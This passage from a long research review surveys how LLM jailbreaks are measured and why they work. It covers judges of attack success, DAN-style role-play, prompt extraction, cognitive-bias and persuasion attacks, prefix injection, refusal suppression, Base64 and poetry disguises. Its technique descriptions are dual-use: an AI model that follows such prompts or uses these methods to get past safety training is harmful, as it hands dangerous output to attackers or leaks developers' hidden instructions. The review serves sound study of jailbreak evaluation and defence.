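Unless the true positive rate (TPR) is 100%, the correction raises every success rate below 50% and lowers every rate above it. It doesn't account for false alarms. Rao and colleagues report that the correction greatly increased the success rate of instruction repetition, which they attribute to discrepancies between GPT-4 and the annotators. But the formula would have raised any rate below 50%, so the direction of the change isn't evidence that GPT-4 had missed successes.

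One could instead use the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of real failures that the judge calls successes. The estimated rate of real successes is then

$$\frac{r - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

In the example, the false positive rate is 42 out of 80, or 0.525, and the formula gives $(0.6 - 0.525)/(0.9 - 0.525) = 0.2$, as it should. The formula only works if the judge makes errors at the same rates in the labelled sample as in the rest of the data. Since cognitive hacking fooled GPT-4 more often than other attacks did, each type of attack would need its own error rates, and 800 labels spread over four models and four tasks leave few for estimating each rate. For this study, the human labels are a better guide than the corrected rates.

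### Answers that are no use to an attacker

Studies of forbidden output have often used the simpler test of whether the model refused. Zou and colleagues, for instance, searched responses to their computer-generated strings for phrases typical of refusals. The absence of such phrases suggests that the attack worked, but the response may still be useless to the attacker.

For *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 harmful questions, disguised each one using 11 published attack methods, and sent the resulting 660 prompts to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They discarded responses that contained phrases such as "I'm sorry" and labelled 330 others by hand. They counted a response as a success only if it reflected what the attacker wanted and answered the original question clearly and completely.

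The reported error rates imply that only 73 of the 330 responses (22%) met this standard. A search for refusal phrases would have counted all 330 as successes.

A jailbreak can fail even when the model is willing to answer. Some attack methods reword a question repeatedly or split it into pieces, which changes its meaning, so the model answers a question the attacker didn't ask. When Huang and colleagues counted only answers to the original question as successes, some of these methods had success rates well below those first reported. Small models may also lose track of a complicated disguise and produce something incoherent, which makes them look safer than larger models even though their safety training is no better.

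Souly and colleagues addressed the problem in 2024 in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. According to Huang and colleagues, the StrongREJECT method uses a model to rate each response on whether it refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. This improves on searching responses for apologies, which counts a vague answer the same as detailed instructions.

Huang and colleagues ran several existing tests on their 330 responses. These included a classifier trained for the HarmBench benchmark, the judge from the JailbreakRadar benchmark, StrongREJECT, and a test based on Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to recognize unsafe content. In the table below, recall is the share of real successes that a test found (the same as its TPR), and precision is the share of its reported successes that were real.

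| Test | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0% | No correct reports | 77.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 25.7% | 69.2% | 80.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 84.9% | 53.4% | 80.3% |
| JailbreakRadar | 98.6% | 23.6% | 29.1% |
| JailMeter | 94.5% | 93.2% | 97.3% |

The accuracy column can be misleading. The Llama Guard test found none of the 73 real successes and still scored 78%, because most of the responses were failures. StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier have almost the same accuracy, but StrongREJECT missed about three quarters of the successes, while the classifier reported nearly as many false successes as real ones.

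JailbreakRadar performs almost like the judge that labels everything a success. Its recall and precision imply that it counted about 305 successes, of which 72 were real. Rao and colleagues' formula would correct the count of 305 to about 301.

JailMeter removes irrelevant material from a response before judging it. One model splits the response into short units of meaning, and another picks out those that bear on the original harmful question. Two more models score the selection for relevance and conciseness, and the selection goes through further rounds until its overall score stops improving. A final model then decides whether what remains answers the question. This process removes the story or other padding that an attack introduces, which Huang and colleagues call "jailbreak noise" and blame for many errors by other judges. The judge also receives only the original question and the response,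 not the attack.

The final step identifies the intent of the question, summarizes the response and compares the two. This step alone reached 87.9% accuracy, higher than any of the older tests. So a good part of the improvement came from clear grading instructions, and the filtering added another nine points.

The comparison favours JailMeter, since its designers also chose the standard of success. Some of the other tests were meant to detect harmful or policy-breaking text, and a response can be harmful without being a complete answer. All 73 successes also came from one model. Huang and colleagues then tested JailMeter on 100 ordinary instructions that GPT-4 had answered properly. It scored 100%, but so would a test that labelled every response a success. They acknowledge that an attacker could still write text aimed at the judge.

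A complete answer can also be wrong. JailMeter doesn't check whether a recipe would work, and most people who label such responses couldn't tell either. Nikolić and colleagues (2025) got around this problem in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Huang and colleagues report that the team trained models to refuse questions in subjects such as mathematics, where answers are easy to verify, and tested whether a jailbroken model still got them right. Huang and colleagues object that mathematics may be a poor stand-in for real harmful requests. That seems fair, but this method is so far one of the few ways to measure correctness without having someone test a dangerous answer.

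Researchers can also tell the judge in advance what a harmful answer would contain. In Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of more than 1,000 expert-written attack prompts, a panel of model judges uses a separate scoring guide for each prompt. The benchmark also pairs every attack with a harmless request on a similar subject, to check whether the model refuses that too. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

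### Single attempts and reusable attacks

Even with a perfect judge, the attack success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Language models can respond differently to the same input, and Kumari points out that a prompt that fails once may work when someone repeats or modifies it. If an attack works 5% of the time and each try is independent, a study that sends each prompt once would report a 5% success rate, but an attacker who tries 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

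An attacker with many harmful questions would also prefer one attack that works for most of them. The research organization FAR.AI counts these reusable attacks in its public ranking of models. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), defines a "universal jailbreak" as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological weapons. FAR.AI ran 1,500 combinations of known techniques against each of four models and calculated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. It was about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI put the cost for those models at more than $14,200.

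The $14,200 figure is a lower limit that reflects how much FAR.AI searched, and a better attack could still be cheap to find. The threshold also excludes many partial successes. An attack that gets answers to 70% of the requests about biological weapons doesn't count as universal, although it would be valuable to someone who needed only one answer.

MLCommons reports a "resilience gap", which is how much a system's performance drops under attack. All 39 models it tested did worse under attack than in normal use. A small gap is a sign of safety only if the starting score is good, because a model that behaves badly without any attack has less room to get worse.

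### Grading the damage

A success rate counts an insult and a working cyberattack equally. Kumari reports that Microsoft says an incident's severity depends on its consequences, such as unauthorized access to data, and not on the jailbreak technique alone.

The Frontier Model Forum's framework for cybersecurity jailbreaks quantifies this idea with four scores, each from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

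| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | About the same as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a large budget, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

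The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how much the other scores can change it. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that helps someone flood a website with traffic. Criminals can already buy that service, so the gain is zero unless the model does it better. A developer should still deal with a problem that scores zero, but through its ordinary policies and security procedures.

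Anthropic published an early draft of a similar scheme when it made Claude Fable 5 available again after the suspension in June 2026. Its scale ran from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and used nearly the same four measures, as SecurityBrief UK reported in July. Anthropic proposed it because the industry had no common standard for describing how severe a jailbreak is.

Capability gain would have been a useful measure in the dispute over Fable 5. The two sides argued over whether there had been a jailbreak at all, when they could have asked what the testers had obtained that they couldn't have got from other tools. They might still have disagreed about that, but an experiment could have helped settle it.

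The framework's baseline moves as other tools improve. The same jailbreak could score 2 one year and 0 a few years later even if neither the model nor the attack changes. It could also lose points because a competitor released a model with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline suits a company deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it makes the scores unsuitable for tracking whether models are becoming harder to jailbreak. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on it before then.

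## What is cognitive hacking, and how well does it work?

Rao and colleagues concluded that cognitive hacking appeared to be the most successful kind of jailbreak they tested and the most common in the real world. The first conclusion depends heavily on what they counted as success and how many prompts they tried.

### From people to models

The term "cognitive hacking" is older than today's chatbots. Cybenko, Giani and Thompson used it in *Cognitive hacking: a battle for the mind*, published in the magazine *Computer* in 2002, to mean attacks that manipulate people's perceptions. For example, someone might plant a false news story so that investors sell a company's shares. The computers that carry the story work normally, and the damage comes from what people do after reading it.

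Rao and colleagues borrowed the term and applied it to language models instead of people. The attacker deceives the model with an invented situation, or "safe space". They add in a footnote that they don't believe the model is capable of cognition. The term is an analogy with a human reader, who would need some imagination to go along with the text. So their definition covers only the prompt, not what happens inside the model.

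Later researchers kept the name but changed its meaning slightly. *Raccoon* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines cognitive hacking as tricking a model into a hypothetical scenario without constraints. It describes jailbreaking in general in almost the same words, which would make nearly every jailbreak a cognitive hack. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition from *Raccoon* but adds that the method exploits psychological vulnerabilities, restoring the link to psychology that the footnote had disclaimed.

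### "Do Anything Now"

The best-known example is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which spread on Reddit after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In March 2023 Rao and colleagues collected 56,409 posts from Reddit's ChatGPT forum and 9,815 from its OpenAI forum, and counted how often five terms related to jailbreaking appeared. Most of the discussion was about DAN. These counts measure how often people discussed a jailbreak, which may not reflect how well it worked.

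DAN is a family of prompts that people copied and altered. The prompts mainly tell the model to adopt the persona of another AI system that has no restrictions, so that a forbidden answer becomes the character's dialogue. Some versions add a backstory, a sample exchange or a list of the character's principles.

Many prompts from this period also include a made-up authority that outranks the model and gives it instructions. This imitates a developer's system prompt, but the authority exists only in the user's text.

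In DAN prompts, the user also threatens the model with a penalty if it doesn't do as asked. The penalty is fictional, like the character, but refusing has bad consequences within the story.

Finally, the prompt allows two answers, an ordinary "safe" one and an "unlocked" one from the character, so the model can refuse and comply in the same response. This makes success harder to measure, because a program that searches for apologies would find one in the safe answer and might record the attack as failed.

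Rao and colleagues call DAN a combination of instructions and cognitive hacking, since it also tells the model directly what to do. When such a prompt works, the story may contribute little to its success.

### Six prompts

Only six of the 55 attacks in Rao's study use cognitive hacking. Three target code generation, three target summarization, and none target translation or classification.

The three attacks on code generation are long and elaborate, like DAN, and cast the model as "Maximum", a supposedly uncensored AI from 2022. The three attacks on summarization are two or three sentences long and have no character or plot. Each imitates an assistant announcing an odd limitation, such as being able to lengthen articles but not summarize them. Calling both kinds of attack cognitive hacking stretches the category quite far.

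For each task, one prompt is meant to replace the task, one to extract the developer's hidden prompt, and one to deny the user an answer. None of the six prompts is a request for dangerous instructions, so they hardly test the use that made DAN famous, which was getting forbidden output from a safety-trained model.

The most striking figures come from programs that checked outputs for a demanded phrase, a leaked prompt or an empty reply. The programs also counted any reply containing the word "nothing" as empty. Rao and colleagues ran these checks on about 2,400 of their 3,700 attack prompts and left out instruction repetition because the sample was too small.

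| Attack type | Success on gpt-3.5-turbo | Range on the other eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hacking | 99.5% | 40.3–54.7% |
| Direct instruction | 56.9% | 26.5–51.1% |
| Few-shot hacking | 50.3% | 32.3–52.7% |
| Text completion as instruction | 49.9% | 0–47.0% |
| Orthographic | 33.4% | 13.0–39.7% |
| Indirect task deflection | 0.5% | 0–14.9% |

Cognitive hacking was far ahead of the other attack types only on gpt-3.5-turbo. Among the other eight models, it clearly led on only two, the GPT-3 models curie and ada. It was within half a percentage point of few-shot hacking on three models and behind at least one other attack type on the remaining three.

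The nine rates for cognitive hacking are also suspiciously regular, since each matches a whole number of successes out of 201. Gpt-3.5-turbo has 200 successes, three models have exactly 101, and three more are within two of 101. The study used 100 different inputs whenever it varied the input to an attack, so all nine rates probably come from two prompts with 100 inputs each, plus one extra output.

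If so, the simplest explanation for the rates near 50% is that one prompt passed the check on almost every input and the other on almost none. The gap between 50% and 99.5% would then come from a single prompt that worked on gpt-3.5-turbo and failed on most other models. Testing a prompt on a hundred news articles or coding requests can show that the prompt works reliably, but not that cognitive hacking does in general.

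Even the 50% may overstate how often the fiction worked. Ada, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, had a higher rate than the much more capable code-davinci-002, but seems unlikely to have been better at following an elaborate story. Weak models often repeat parts of their input, and repeating five consecutive words counts as leaking the prompt. Across all types of attack, the check for leaked prompts gave OPT a success rate of 99.6%, compared with 11% in the main human evaluation, which covered attacks with various aims.

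The claim that cognitive hacking was the most successful type rests instead on GPT-4's judgments of whether a model had left its task. These are less reliable for cognitive hacking, because it sometimes worked on GPT-4 too. The choice of tasks may also have raised its success rate. The published counts for gpt-3.5-turbo, which cover every type of attack, imply that GPT-4 classified 64% of outputs as successful attacks in code generation and summarization, and 53% in the other two tasks. The simple property tests gave 90% and 9%. All the cognitive hacking prompts belong to the two tasks with the higher rates, so their success rate isn't directly comparable with those of other attack types.

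### A competition with 600,000 prompts

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger collection of attacks, from a 2023 competition called HackAPrompt. More than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts for GPT-3, ChatGPT and FLAN-T5-XXL. Each of the ten challenges gave the model a task such as translation, and competitors had to make it print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key.

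Competitors solved nine of the challenges within a few days. Nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis. Of the 560,161 attempts on the practice site, 7.7% succeeded. The rate was higher, at 83.2%, among the 41,596 prompts submitted for scoring, because competitors submitted what had already worked.

Schulhoff and colleagues had GPT-4 sort 1,000 of the prompts by type, and its labels agreed with their own about 75% of the time. Nearly every prompt contained a plain instruction. In the body of the paper, they list orders to ignore earlier instructions as the next most common type, but in the chart caption they list attacks that continue the developer's text, and neither type is cognitive hacking.

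This differs from Liu and colleagues' collection, in which nearly every prompt involved pretending. The competition's rules probably explain part of the difference. Competitors lost points for every token, so a long backstory lowered their score. The required phrase was also harmless. Models have no safety training against saying that someone has beaten them, so attackers had less need to invent an excuse. Fiction may be more useful for obtaining forbidden output than for making a model abandon its task.

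Schulhoff and colleagues define cognitive hacking as using a role to create a context in which the model is easier to control. They include virtualization, which moves the model into such a context gradually over several prompts, whereas DAN sets up its whole situation in one message. Virtualization overlaps with the gradual escalation that Giarrusso and colleagues classified as data poisoning, so two studies could report different success rates for "role-play" just because they classify long conversations differently.

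Their example of cognitive hacking is a short version of the violent-character prompt from Rao's study. Rao and colleagues label the longer version a mixture of techniques, so even the standard example doesn't isolate cognitive hacking.

### Stealing the prompt

Raccoon is a benchmark for attacks that get an application to reveal its developer's hidden instructions. Wang and colleagues obtained these instructions for 197 custom chatbots built with OpenAI's tools. They wrote three attacks for each of 14 attack types and tried them on seven models.

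Their measure of success is much stricter than Rao's five consecutive words. If $d$ is the hidden prompt and $r$ is the model's response, the recall is

$$\text{recall}(d, r) = \frac{\text{LCS}(d, r)}{|d|}$$

Here $|d|$ is the number of words in the hidden prompt, and $\text{LCS}(d, r)$ is the length of the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. An attack succeeds if the recall is above 0.8. For a hidden prompt of 200 words, the response has to reproduce more than 160 of them in order.

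Without a defence in the developer's prompt, every model was vulnerable to at least one type of attack more than 80% of the time. Two types worked well across all the models: prefix injection, which asks the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase, and distractor instructions, which surround the real request with irrelevant ones. Cognitive hacking was not among the three types that Wang and colleagues chose as most effective against GPT-4-1106, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. They chose prefix injection, distractor instructions and an attack that claims a special exception to the rules.

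The benchmark scores each attack type by its best prompt, so a low rank may only mean that nobody wrote a good prompt of that type. It has separate categories for techniques that a DAN prompt usually combines, including posing hypothetical scenarios, telling the model to ignore its instructions and forbidding the words it would need to refuse. But the published example of cognitive hacking still mixes several techniques. It describes an uncensored assistant, promises the assistant and its mother a cash tip, and warns that a kitten will die whenever it refuses.

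Attack success depended heavily on the model and its defences, so a ranking of attack types means little unless both are named. Developers can add a paragraph telling a model to keep its instructions secret. With such defences, the success rate of the single best attack fell from 99% to 3% on GPT-4-1106, but only from 95% to 90% on Llama 2.

### More refusals

Yadav and colleagues used cognitive hacking to test whether models refuse political questions because the questions are harmful or because the subject is politically sensitive. Half of their 3,600 prompts were based on tweets that the platform had removed or that governments had wanted withheld. For the other half, a language model took questions that are sensitive in China and adapted them to other countries. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

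Yadav and colleagues tried a version of cognitive hacking that presents ethical dilemmas with conflicting objectives, and it increased refusals. If it had weakened them, it ought to have made a model more helpful in cases where the model was refusing questions it could safely answer.

They sorted answers into complete refusals, partial refusals, full answers and irrelevant ones. In a partial refusal, the model expresses disapproval but provides at least some of what the user asked for. Partial refusals are one reason to be careful with the result, because counting only complete refusals could give a different result for the same attack than counting any expression of disapproval.

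A plausible explanation for the increase is that many political questions seem harmless, so a model that would have answered the plain question may react to the strange story around it. By 2025 developers had also had more than two years to train models on well-known role-play attacks, so the style itself may have become a warning sign. The result from Yadav and colleagues shows that the effect can go in either direction, but they didn't try to obtain bomb recipes, so it doesn't show that fiction fails for requests like that.

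### Persuasion, biases and overload

Several other attacks draw on human psychology but don't need a fictional situation. Persuasion attacks give the model reasons to comply, and cognitive overload attacks hide the request in a complicated task. Cognitive-bias attacks word the request to exploit a known error in human judgement.

A prompt can combine any of these forms of persuasion with a fiction, as DAN does with its penalties. A polite message from a supposed researcher who explains why the information matters is also persuasion, but it gives the model no role to play. Cognitive hacking in Rao's sense usually changes the situation presented to the model as well as the argument.

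Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Synergistic Cognitive Biases to Bypass Safety in LLMs*, compared all three approaches on the same harmful requests. They started from a published list of 154 human biases, including anchoring (letting the first piece of information received influence later judgements too much), authority bias (giving too much weight to an expert's opinion) and the gambler's fallacy (believing that a run of bad luck makes good luck more likely).

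A single bias had limited and inconsistent effects. Some pairs of biases worked better than either bias alone, and others worked worse. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a language model to choose combinations and rewrite harmful requests using them. They call this method CognitiveAttack.

They first had DeepSeek-R1, an open model from China, write about 7,000 examples with one bias and 5,000 with several. They trained a smaller model to imitate these examples, then improved it with reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher reward. The reward for turning an original request $x_0$ into a new one, $x'$, was

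$$R = \alpha \cdot S(y) + (1 - \alpha) \cdot I(x_0, x')$$

$S(y)$ measures how harmful the target's response $y$ was, according to a model judge, and $I(x_0, x')$ measures how well the rewrite preserved the original intent. Both range from −1 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets their relative weight. With equal weights, a rewrite that got the most harmful possible response but lost the original meaning entirely would earn zero reward. This should discourage the attacker model from replacing a dangerous question with an easy one.

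The comparison covered 30 models. Yang and colleagues used PAP (Zeng et al., 2024) for persuasion and a method from Xu et al. (2023) for cognitive overload. The table shows some of the attack success rates.

| Target model | Persuasion | Combined biases | Cognitive overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 79.8% | 86.8% | 5.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.8% | 76.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.8% | 71.8% | 7.5% |
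| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 49.5% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.0% | 38.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 13.8% | 1.3% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 12.8% | 1.3% |
| Average of all 30 | 31.6% | 60.1% | 6.3% |

Success rates varied widely between models. Persuasion worked on about 80% of requests to Vicuna-13B, an older open model, and on none of those to o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. Combining biases worked better than persuasion on 29 of the 30 models, but on o4-mini it did slightly worse than PAIR (15.0%), an older method in which a language model repeatedly revises its prompt based on the target's replies.

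Much of CognitiveAttack's advantage could come from its training rather than from the biases. It learned from thousands of examples and a reward for success, so its lead over persuasion doesn't show that biases work better. A fairer test would give an attacker model the same training but let it use any wording.

Yang and colleagues also used the same kind of judge to calculate the reward and to measure the final success rate. A model trained with reinforcement learning tends to learn whatever the judge rewards, including its mistakes, so some of the 60.1% may be responses that the judge overrates. The reward for preserving intent helps only to the extent that intent is scored accurately. One of their published examples starts from a request for fake news about a politician and ends up asking for a "balanced" article that mixes real achievements with unverified allegations. A model that agreed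 to this milder request would not have done quite what the attacker originally asked.

### Is it still the most successful?

The nine models Rao tested date from 2023 or earlier, and none of the later evidence clearly shows that cognitive hacking is the most effective attack. In the Italian classroom challenge, impersonation and fiction worked only about as well as persuasion, though the challenge used a single small model.

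The comparison by Yang and colleagues offers some indirect evidence on newer models. It includes a method labelled "HJ", which probably stands for human jailbreaks, meaning prompts that ordinary users wrote and shared. If so, most of them are likely to be role-play. Their average success rate was 24.4%, less than half the rate for combined biases. They never succeeded against GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or OpenAI's three small reasoning models. They succeeded 68.8% of the time against DeepSeek-R1 and 77.5% against the December 2024 version of DeepSeek-V3, but only 22.5% against the next version of DeepSeek-V3, released three months later.

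These figures suggest that the famous prompts stopped working on some models but stayed effective on others released around the same time. They don't show that fictional framing in general stopped working, because a developer can train a model to recognize DAN without making it resist a new story, and testing only a fixed set of old prompts wouldn't reveal the difference. The models compared are also no longer the strongest. FAR.AI's 2026 search covered newer ones, but it tested combinations of techniques, so its results don't show how role-play compares with other techniques.

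The claim that cognitive hacking is the most successful kind of jailbreak therefore seems to apply only to gpt-3.5-turbo in early 2023, and the evidence is weak even for that model. The claim that it was the most common kind has better support, at least for prompts that people shared online at the time. Its popularity may have helped make it seem effective, since people are more likely to see, copy and improve a prompt that tells an entertaining story.

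### Does the human analogy explain anything?

The name "cognitive hacking" suggests these attacks work on models for the same reasons deception works on people. Schulhoff and colleagues compare prompt hacking with social engineering, in which a criminal talks an employee into handing over a password. They point out that a company can patch a software bug but perhaps not a brain, and they think prompt hacking may also be impossible to eliminate. The comparison is a useful warning, because no list of forbidden phrases will cover every story an attacker might tell.

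The analogy is less good at predicting which stories will work. Schulhoff and colleagues found that "please" was among the 50 most common words in the competition's prompts but appeared significantly less often in successful ones. They concluded that treating a model like a person doesn't necessarily help an attacker, although people often assume that being kind to a chatbot improves its answers. The competition's scoring penalized length, which weakens this evidence because skilled competitors had good reason to cut polite words. Schulhoff and colleagues also note that training models to be helpful might change the pattern.

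Yang and colleagues take the analogy much further, arguing that the way biases reinforce one another closely mirrors human cognition. But the biases in their experiment are properties of the prompts, which a language model was instructed to write. A prompt that cites a prestigious institute may succeed because the model gives experts too much weight, or because the citation makes the request look like ordinary journalism. In the second case, the model has misjudged the request's purpose without showing authority bias. To show that an attack exploits the gambler's fallacy, one would have to test how models estimate odds and then check whether those with the strongest fallacy are also the easiest to attack this way.

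The parts of DAN could be tested more simply. A researcher could replace the story with irrelevant text, keeping the instructions and the prompt's length the same, and see whether the success rate falls. If it doesn't, the story wasn't helping the attack. If it does, the researcher could keep the story's structure but make it less believable, to see whether the model becomes harder to fool, as a human victim should. The kitten and the mother's cash tip in the Raccoon example suggest that attackers, at least, don't expect plausibility to matter much.

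The three summarization prompts in Rao's study fit the analogy worst. They contain no persona, threat or argument, only a few sentences written as though the assistant had already declined its task. A language model may continue this text as if it were the start of its own answer, whereas a person would know that someone else had written it.

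## Why does safety training leave these openings?

Safety training makes refusals more likely, but a model still tends to continue whatever text it is given. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety-trained models. The first is competing objectives, where refusing can conflict with other behaviour that training rewards. The second is mismatched generalization, where a model can understand many kinds of request that its safety training never covered.

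### Competing objectives

Developers train a chat model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. The model usually refuses when a harmful request is stated plainly. But an attacker can word the request so that refusing would also mean disobeying a harmless instruction or writing text that is very unlikely under its training.

Prefix injection, one of the strongest attacks in the Raccoon benchmark, asks the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. The phrase is harmless, and training penalizes models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model complies. In the text it learned from, people who have just agreed enthusiastically seldom refuse in the next sentence, so an answer is more likely to follow than a refusal.

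Refusal suppression relies more on the model's tendency to follow instructions. The attacker sets style rules that forbid apologies, disclaimers and the words that refusals usually contain. Following those rules makes the usual openings of a refusal less likely, and once the model has started to answer, it is unlikely to stop abruptly. DAN prompts combine the two methods by giving long instructions for playing a character and asking the model to begin its reply with the character's name.

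Wei and colleagues argue that larger models will have the same conflict, because it comes from how developers score a model during training. They use the example of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that they describe as the basis for GPT-4. In simplified form, its training maximized

$$\text{score} = \text{reward} - \beta \cdot \text{drift} + \gamma \cdot \text{prediction}$$

The reward is higher for answers that people would prefer. Drift measures how far the model has moved from its earlier version, and prediction measures how well it still predicts ordinary text. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much drift and prediction count. These two terms protect the model's general abilities, but they also penalize a refusal where it would be an unlikely continuation.

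A developer might overcome that penalty by rewarding refusals more heavily or training on more prompts of this kind, but the formula doesn't show how much would be enough.

### Mismatched generalization

Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses a far larger and more varied collection of text than safety training does. A model can therefore pick up abilities that its developers never thought to cover when they taught it to refuse.

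Base64 is the clearest example. Large models seem to learn this encoding during pretraining and can follow instructions written in it. Safety training probably contains few or no harmful requests in Base64. The model understands such a request well enough to answer it, but the request looks nothing like the ones it learned to refuse.

Many other disguises could work for the same reason, including other codes, rare synonyms, translation and unusual output formats. Hiding the harmful request in a long run of unrelated ones could also work.

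If this account is right, a more capable model can be easier to attack. A model that can't read Base64, for example, can't follow a harmful request encoded in it. The account also suggests a different remedy from the one for competing objectives. Developers could in principle extend safety training to each new ability, but they would have to know what those abilities are.

### Thirty attacks on three models

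Wei and colleagues tested 30 prompt methods, including a plain request as a control, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests and labelled the answers by hand. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave an on-topic answer, even an inaccurate one. They counted a response as unclear if the model didn't understand the request or answered a different one.

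| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| AIM, a popular role-play prompt | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| "Developer mode" role-play | 78% | 53% | 0% |
| Base64 request and answer | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| Base64 request only | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Base64 answer only | 0% | 6% | 3% |
| At least one attack succeeds | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Role-play worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4. This fits Rao and colleagues' results, in which cognitive hacking worked far better than other attacks only on gpt-3.5-turbo. Role-play almost always failed on Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues give its success rate as zero, although their results show 9% for a variant that first asks for a rant about content rules.

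"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" cites evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. Claude also refused a harmless request placed inside the same role-play prompts, so it may have learned to reject that style of prompt rather than to recognize dangerous requests. The training gave no general protection against jailbreaks, since encoding requests in Base64 worked slightly more often on Claude than on GPT-4.

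GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted Base64 for a different reason. Its responses were unclear in 91% of cases, and it couldn't follow harmless instructions in Base64 either.

Encoding both the request and the answer worked much better than encoding either one alone. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that what a model has already written affects whether it refuses. An answer that begins in Base64 doesn't look like the start of an ordinary answer, so the model is less likely to stop and refuse. Prefix injection exploits the same dependence on the first few words.

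They also tested competing objectives by changing one part of an attack at a time. On GPT-4, prefix injection succeeded on 22% of requests with an agreeable opening but on only 6% with a bland greeting. Refusal suppression's success rate fell from 25% to zero when they reversed its rules. Both differences are consistent with competing objectives, but with only 32 requests, the first is just seven successes against two. Prefix injection never worked on Claude, so safety training can sometimes outweigh the competing objective.

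Combined attacks were much stronger. Prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 together succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4 and 66% to Claude. A longer combination reached 94% on GPT-4 and 81% on Claude. It also succeeded on 93% and 87%, respectively, of 317 further requests that the researchers had not seen while designing their attacks. The combinations failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, apparently because it couldn't follow them.

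The experiment supports both accounts, but only indirectly, because the researchers couldn't inspect the companies' training data. Mismatched generalization is especially easy to claim after the fact, because whenever a disguise works, one can suppose that safety training missed it. Wei and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using their two principles to design new attacks, which did better than most of the popular ones.

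They conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A simpler model that checks requests for a stronger one can't flag a harmful request written in Base64 if it can't decode it. In their tests even GPT-4 usually failed to follow requests in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution code, but they expected a later model to be able to, which would give safety training another ability to cover.

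### Requests in verse

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested poetry, a disguise that people can read too. They wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each ending in an explicit instruction to do something harmful, and sent them to 25 models. The models gave unsafe answers 62% of the time.

The Indian Express article *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* puts the number of systems jailbroken by poetry at 31. That matches the number in a later study by some of the same researchers, which used other literary styles.

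Handwritten poems might have worked because the researchers were good at writing them. Bisconti and colleagues therefore had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 harmful requests from an MLCommons benchmark into verse, with the same instructions each time. Success rose from 8% for the prose requests to 43% for the poems. The effect varied greatly between companies:

| Company | Prose | Poetry |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
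| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

Mismatched generalization explains fairly well why poems can draw unsafe answers. Models have read a great deal of poetry, but safety training probably contains few dangerous requests in verse. The low rates of unsafe answers for OpenAI and Anthropic show that the gap isn't inevitable. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave fewer unsafe answers to the poems than to the prose.

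Bisconti and colleagues report that smaller models resisted poetry better than larger ones from the same company, though their results show this for only some model families. They suggest that a small model may fail to find the request behind the metaphor, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to read Base64. In the GPT-5 family, the converted poems succeeded 6.1% of the time against the full model, 3.7% against the mini version and 1.5% against the nano version. But the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models was more vulnerable than the larger one (23.3% against 8.9%), and the smaller of the two Qwen models was also more vulnerable.

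The study also can't show that verse itself caused the increase. DeepSeek-R1 changed the vocabulary and length of the requests as well as their form, and there was no control in which the same model rewrote them as ordinary prose. The judges counted any response that went along with a harmful request as unsafe, so a successful attack didn't have to produce usable instructions.

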